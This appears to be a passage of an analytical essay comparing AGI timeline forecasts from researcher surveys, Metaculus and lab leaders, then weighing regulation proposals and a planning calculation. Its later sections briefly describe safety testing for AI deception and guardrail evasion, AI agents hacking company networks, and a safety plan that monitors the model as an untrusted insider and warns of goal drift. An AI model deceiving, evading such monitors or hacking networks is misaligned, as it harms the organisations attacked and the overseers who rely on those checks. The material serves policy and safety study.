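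The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has lost patience with sceptics who set a new test each time AI passes the last one. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. This criticism is only partly fair to LeCun, who was asking for AI to understand the physical world long before these proofs appeared. He has not softened his position. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* reported a lecture whose message was that AI with only language and tokens will never master the physical world.

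### Surveys of AI researchers

In the largest survey of researchers, conducted in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and others estimated the chance that it would exist by certain years. Grace's team fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gives HLMI a 10% chance of existing by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

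They asked other respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The average forecast reached a 50% chance only in 2116. Grace had found a similar gap in 2016 and 2022.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable | Gap |
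|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | about 740 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The second date should be no later than the first, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Customers' preference for a human priest or nurse can't explain the gap if respondents read the question carefully, because it asks what machines could do, not what people would accept. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that most researchers had never thought about the question in these terms and made up an answer on the spot. If so, small changes of wording can have large effects. The 2047 figure is the more natural one to compare with a forecast of AGI, but it is not a precise estimate, since the answer moves by 69 years with the wording.

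Grace also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and Alexander checked the answers in 2023. The 2016 forecasts looked very good. Of the milestones he could grade, six had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. The 2022 forecasts were much worse. Nine milestones had come early and none late, and the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. ChatGPT met five of the nine about three months after the survey closed, although the median forecasts had been four to ten years. The respondents also expected AI to master poker in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019.

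One explanation is that people pick a distance that sounds reasonable and repeat it whatever the year. Alexander cites Platt's law, which says that forecasts of transformative AI are always about 30 years away. Between 2016 and 2022 the median milestone forecast moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if researchers had simply repeated the same distance. The HLMI forecast didn't fit this pattern, falling from 45 years away in the 2016 survey to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The researchers had therefore begun to change their minds once ChatGPT appeared.

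### Metaculus

Forecasting is a skill of its own, and most AI researchers have no training in it. Metaculus is a website where people forecast the answers to thousands of questions and earn points for accuracy. It combines their forecasts and gives more weight to people with good records.

Alexander outlines Metaculus's two main questions on AGI. The easier one, about "weakly general" AI, requires a system that can pass the SAT (an American university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one, about "general AI", requires a system that can give expert-level answers in any subject, pass programming interviews and assemble a construction kit. Both also require the system to explain its choices and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation. Both standards are lower than HLMI, and neither includes the scientific invention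 that Hassabis requires.

Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours reported in March 2025 that the forecasting crowd's median date for general AI was 2031, whereas in 2020 the median had been about 50 years away. Hassabis had just said three to five years, so the crowd expected general AI slightly later than he did, even though its target was easier in most respects. The 2031 forecast also predates every proof described above.

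Metaculus's record on AI is decent but weaker than its record on other subjects. Alexander reports an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, which compared Metaculus with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points over all the questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. It did much worse on the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that Metaculus forecasters still expected a proof in the 2040s as late as July 2026, and in about 2035 just before the proof came. Many of them don't update their forecasts often, so the published date lagged behind what active forecasters believed, but Mowshowitz doubts that any careful forecaster expected a proof near 2026.

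Crowds can also overshoot. Within a week after the proof, bettors in one market went from a 5% to an over 50% chance that someone would resolve P versus NP, the central open question of computer science, before 2028. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

### Why crowds and surveys give later dates

The surveys and the lab leaders differ partly because they are forecasting different things. HLMI covers every task, including plumbing and surgery, and requires machines to be cheaper than people, a condition none of the lab leaders sets. A researcher could agree with Legg about minimal AGI in 2028 and still put HLMI in the 2040s. The surveys are also old. Grace's respondents answered before AI agents could do useful work, and their forecast for HLMI was already 13 years earlier than the previous year's. A new survey would very likely give an even earlier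 date.

Lab leaders also know things that outsiders do not. For example, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a model that the public could not use. But companies usually release such models within months, so inside knowledge might justify predicting AGI about a year earlier than outsiders do, but not twenty years earlier.

Incentives are harder to weigh. Executives who need to raise billions of dollars benefit when investors believe AGI is near, which is a good reason to discount their dates somewhat. The same caution applies to LeCun, because AMI Labs raised its money on the premise that LLMs will fail. Academics have a weaker incentive to predict distant dates, because a forecast of 30 years sounds sensible and nobody will hold them to it.

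The accuracy of past forecasts is better evidence than anyone's motives, and the errors depend on the kind of task. In 2016 researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037. Those forecasts were 40 and 11 years too late. But in 2016 they also expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and in 2023 none could. LeCun would have predicted this difference between mathematics and laundry, and it is a reason to bring the 2047 forecast forward a long way for work whose results a computer can check, but by much less for manual work.

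## Was Hassabis the cautious one, and what follows for policy and safety planning?

Hassabis has never been cautious about dates compared with the researchers who put HLMI in 2047, but he has a reputation for caution because he is compared with other lab leaders. On the Davos panel in January 2026, after speaking to Amodei, the chair told Hassabis he had been "a little more cautious" the year before, according to the transcript by A Letter a Day. Fortune drew the same contrast that week between Hassabis's even odds within the decade and Amodei's prediction of Nobel-level AI research in several fields within two years. Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop* reports that Amodei told Hassabis "I prefer your timelines". He meant that he would like them to be right, since Hassabis had just said a slightly slower pace would be good for society.

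### How well the reputation holds up

The difference in dates was real in January, but most of it had gone by October. Hassabis's high bar for AGI explains some of the earlier gap, but it doesn't make him a cautious forecaster, because anyone can get a later date by choosing a harder target. His window now starts in the year Legg gives for minimal AGI, a much lower bar, so his forecast is bolder than Legg's from December 2025.

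Hassabis has also been unusually open about what AI still lacks. He thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of AlphaGo or the Transformer, the network design behind LLMs, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). This is the best evidence of his caution, because outsiders can check whether such breakthroughs happen. But nobody can schedule a breakthrough, so a forecaster waiting for one or two ought to give a wide range. Hassabis's range was five years wide in January and only one year wide in October.

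Hassabis's Nobel Prize for work on proteins is poor evidence of forecasting skill, though his standing as a scientist commands "rare respect across AI's warring camps", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, cites an analysis of 95 AI predictions in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from amateurs'. It also cites two Nobel laureates who erred in opposite directions. Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power as "moonshine" days before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction, and Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do.

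Hassabis has a much better claim to caution about risk. In January 2023 he urged competitors to be more careful and compared some of them to experimentalists who don't realise they are holding dangerous material, according to Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*. Four months later he said AGI might be a few years away. The two statements are consistent, since someone who expects a dangerous technology soon has more reason to worry about it. In Time's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he named his main worries as harmful use by people and loss of control over systems that improve themselves. Amodei shares both worries, so caution about risk separates Hassabis from LeCun but not from Amodei.

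Commercial motives could push his dates either way. A short forecast attracts investors, but a long one suggests rivals' leads are not decisive and gives customers and regulators less cause for alarm. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* notes that DeepMind worked for years without pressure to add to Google's profits and has since become central to the company. Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis also runs, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, and 澎湃新闻 gives Isomorphic's progress in drug discovery as one basis for his shorter forecast. His evidence and his financial interest therefore come partly from the same company. But that money arrived five months before the October interview, and most of the other incentives already existed when his dates were moving later.

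### What Hassabis wants governments to do

In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called on the United States to set up a standards body for the most advanced AI models. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers under government supervision. AI companies would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

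The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer had released it openly. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. At first, laboratories would volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, signs of deception and attempts to get round safety guardrails. They would revise the tests perhaps every quarter, and in time they would write private ones that developers could not train for. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass it before entering the US market. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

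Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of 2026. He said that within 18 months, open-source models that no government controls could contain today's hacking capabilities and worse biological and nuclear threats. Fortune (2026) called the idea "politically astute", and it does require little at first. But it leaves a gap, because a laboratory can use a model internally for months before the pre-release review. If the main danger comes from systems that speed up AI research, much of that danger would arise before the testers saw the model.

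In the October profile, Hassabis said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". According to 澎湃新闻, his reasoning was that governments that rush to legislate before they understand the technology will almost certainly get it wrong. Kanchwala thought this was hard to reconcile with a warning Hassabis had given the week before at a summit in Dublin, that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless companies and governments raised their standards. Earlier in 2026, AI agents had broken into company networks, including that of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026), Hassabis called such incidents "early warning shots" and said AI systems were not yet powerful enough to do major damage.

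The Dublin warning and the remark about regulation are compatible. InternetUA reports that in the same speech Hassabis backed an international standards body whose certification would be proportionate to the risk and could change quickly with the technology. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he had asked in June for "smart regulation" that is "fleet-footed". He has consistently wanted rules that regulators can revise, and he opposes detailed, fixed laws.

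His condition for legislating is a harder problem, because he wrote in his essay that advances in AI were outpacing people's understanding of it. If lawmakers must wait for understanding, and it keeps falling behind, they will still be waiting when AGI arrives. His staged plan would avoid this if it had a deadline, but he did not say who would judge the tests to be robust, or by when.

His slogan is also too strong. A serious accident can't be undone the way a bad rule can be repealed. Governments also still regulate when they have no settled rules. In June 2026 the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. Hassabis told Axios that this was "a bit of a wake-up call".

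Amodei wants a stronger regulator from the start, with the power to block unsafe models. He has proposed an agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The body Hassabis proposes would have much the same power in its mandatory phase, so the two differ mainly over who would hold it and how soon. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's proposal, according to Peers in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Altman's call for limits on recursive self-improvement goes further in one respect, because it concerns what laboratories do before they release a model.

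LeCun asks for the least regulation. He has long argued that governments should regulate the uses of AI and leave research and open models alone. This follows from his belief that LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence. But the Dublin warning was about agents that hack into networks, which they can do without human-level intelligence.

### A safeguard that takes three years

Suppose a government starts building an AI inspectorate in December 2026, with its own staff, computers and private tests, and the work takes three years. The planner needs to know how likely it is that the AI to be inspected will arrive before the inspectorate opens in December 2029, and the answer depends on which forecast the planner uses.

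Legg and Amodei both have medians before December 2029, so both put the chance of AGI by the end of that year above half. Amodei also gave 90% by early 2036, and a straight line from his median to that point gives 55 to 60% by the end of 2029. Hassabis attached no probability to his October window. His chance is a little over half if his median is the middle of the window, around April 2029, and much higher if he meant the window to hold most of the probability.

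The Metaculus median of 2031 falls after the inspectorate opens, so it requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. If the chance of arrival is the same every year and the median is m years away, the chance of arrival within t years is

P = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

With t = 3 and m = 4.5, which puts the median in mid-2031, P is about 37%. That median dates from March 2025, so a current figure would probably be higher.

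Respondents to the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points rises two percentage points a year and reaches about 15% at the end of 2029. More than half of that 15% was for years that have now passed without HLMI, and removing it would leave about 7%. But respondents also underestimated how fast AI would improve after 2023, which suggests a higher figure, so 15% is reasonable for planning.

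| Forecast | Target | Chance that it arrives before December 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | Over 50% |
| Amodei | Powerful AI | About 55 to 60% |
| Hassabis | AGI | About 50% or more, if his window is centred on his median |
| Metaculus, March 2025 | General AI | About 37% |
| 2023 survey | HLMI | About 15% |

Suppose the planner can also buy a cruder stopgap that would be ready within weeks and last until the inspectorate opens. If the target arrives before the inspectorate opens, the stopgap would prevent $1 billion of damage. It is therefore worth up to P × $1 billion, which is at least $500 million on the lab leaders' forecasts, $370 million on the Metaculus forecast and $150 million on the survey's.

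At $100 million, the stopgap is worth buying under any of these forecasts. At $400 million, it is still worth buying for a planner who trusts Hassabis, Legg or Amodei, but not for one who trusts the survey. Choosing among the three lab leaders' forecasts could change the decision only if the price were above about $500 million. Whether Hassabis is more cautious than Amodei therefore makes almost no difference to what a government should do, but trusting the lab leaders over the survey raises the most it should pay by a factor of three or four.

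The calculation treats the five targets as equally dangerous, but they are not. HLMI requires physical skills such as fitting a sink, and a system could do great harm through hacking long before it had them. The survey's 15% is therefore too low an estimate of the chance that the inspectorate will be needed by that date. If the potential loss is much larger than $1 billion, even a 7% chance would justify a large expense.

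### The case against hurrying

Hassabis's fear of getting regulation wrong is a fair objection to acting early. A law that names a particular test may still require it after it has stopped being useful for newer models, and large companies can absorb the cost of useless paperwork more easily than smaller competitors. This is a strong objection to rules that are hard to change, but a weak one to training inspectors, buying computers for tests and protecting models from theft, which would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2029 or 2040.

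Another danger is that if governments hurry to prepare for 2029 and powerful AI doesn't arrive, people will find the next warning harder to believe. This could easily happen even if the lab leaders' forecasts are good, since Amodei's numbers leave a chance of more than 40% that powerful AI will not exist by December 2029. Officials can guard against this by publishing odds instead of a single date, and by tying their strictest measures to what models can do. Hassabis's proposal would tie review to a model's benchmark scores, whatever the year.

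Developers have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them. Shah and colleagues, who include Legg but not Hassabis, call this the "evidence dilemma". They say they are highly uncertain about timing but find it "plausible" that powerful AI will exist by 2030. Their benchmark is a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, so it excludes the control of a body, which Hassabis requires. They give no median estimate, and their plan doesn't need one, because a plausible early date is reason enough to prepare.

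They want "anytime" safeguards, meaning ones that developers could put in place quickly if necessary, so they concentrate on measures that fit the way companies already train models. One line of defence is to train the model to do what its developers intend, with AI systems helping people judge work they could not easily check alone. In case that fails, the developers also treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring what it does. If AI speeds up research, there may be very little calendar time to react to new problems, so they expect AI to take on a growing share of the safety work.

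Being ready early means accepting weaker protection. The paper says that some other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but describes them as unlikely to be finished in time, and its plan leaves out research that could take many years. That choice is sensible for a paper about short timelines, but it would be a mistake for the whole field, because if AGI arrives in the late 2030s there will have been time to build something better.

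The plan also assumes that AI developers will keep working within the current paradigm, which it defines broadly enough to include new algorithms. Even so, one of the breakthroughs Hassabis expects could undermine it. The plan sets aside "goal drift", a change in a system's aims as it learns during use, because the models of 2025 learned too weakly after training for it to be a serious risk. It warns that much stronger learning of this kind could invalidate any safety that depends on training. Continual learning is the missing ability that Hassabis emphasized at Davos. A laboratory that achieved it would have to check whether a model that was safe when training ended was still safe after months of work.
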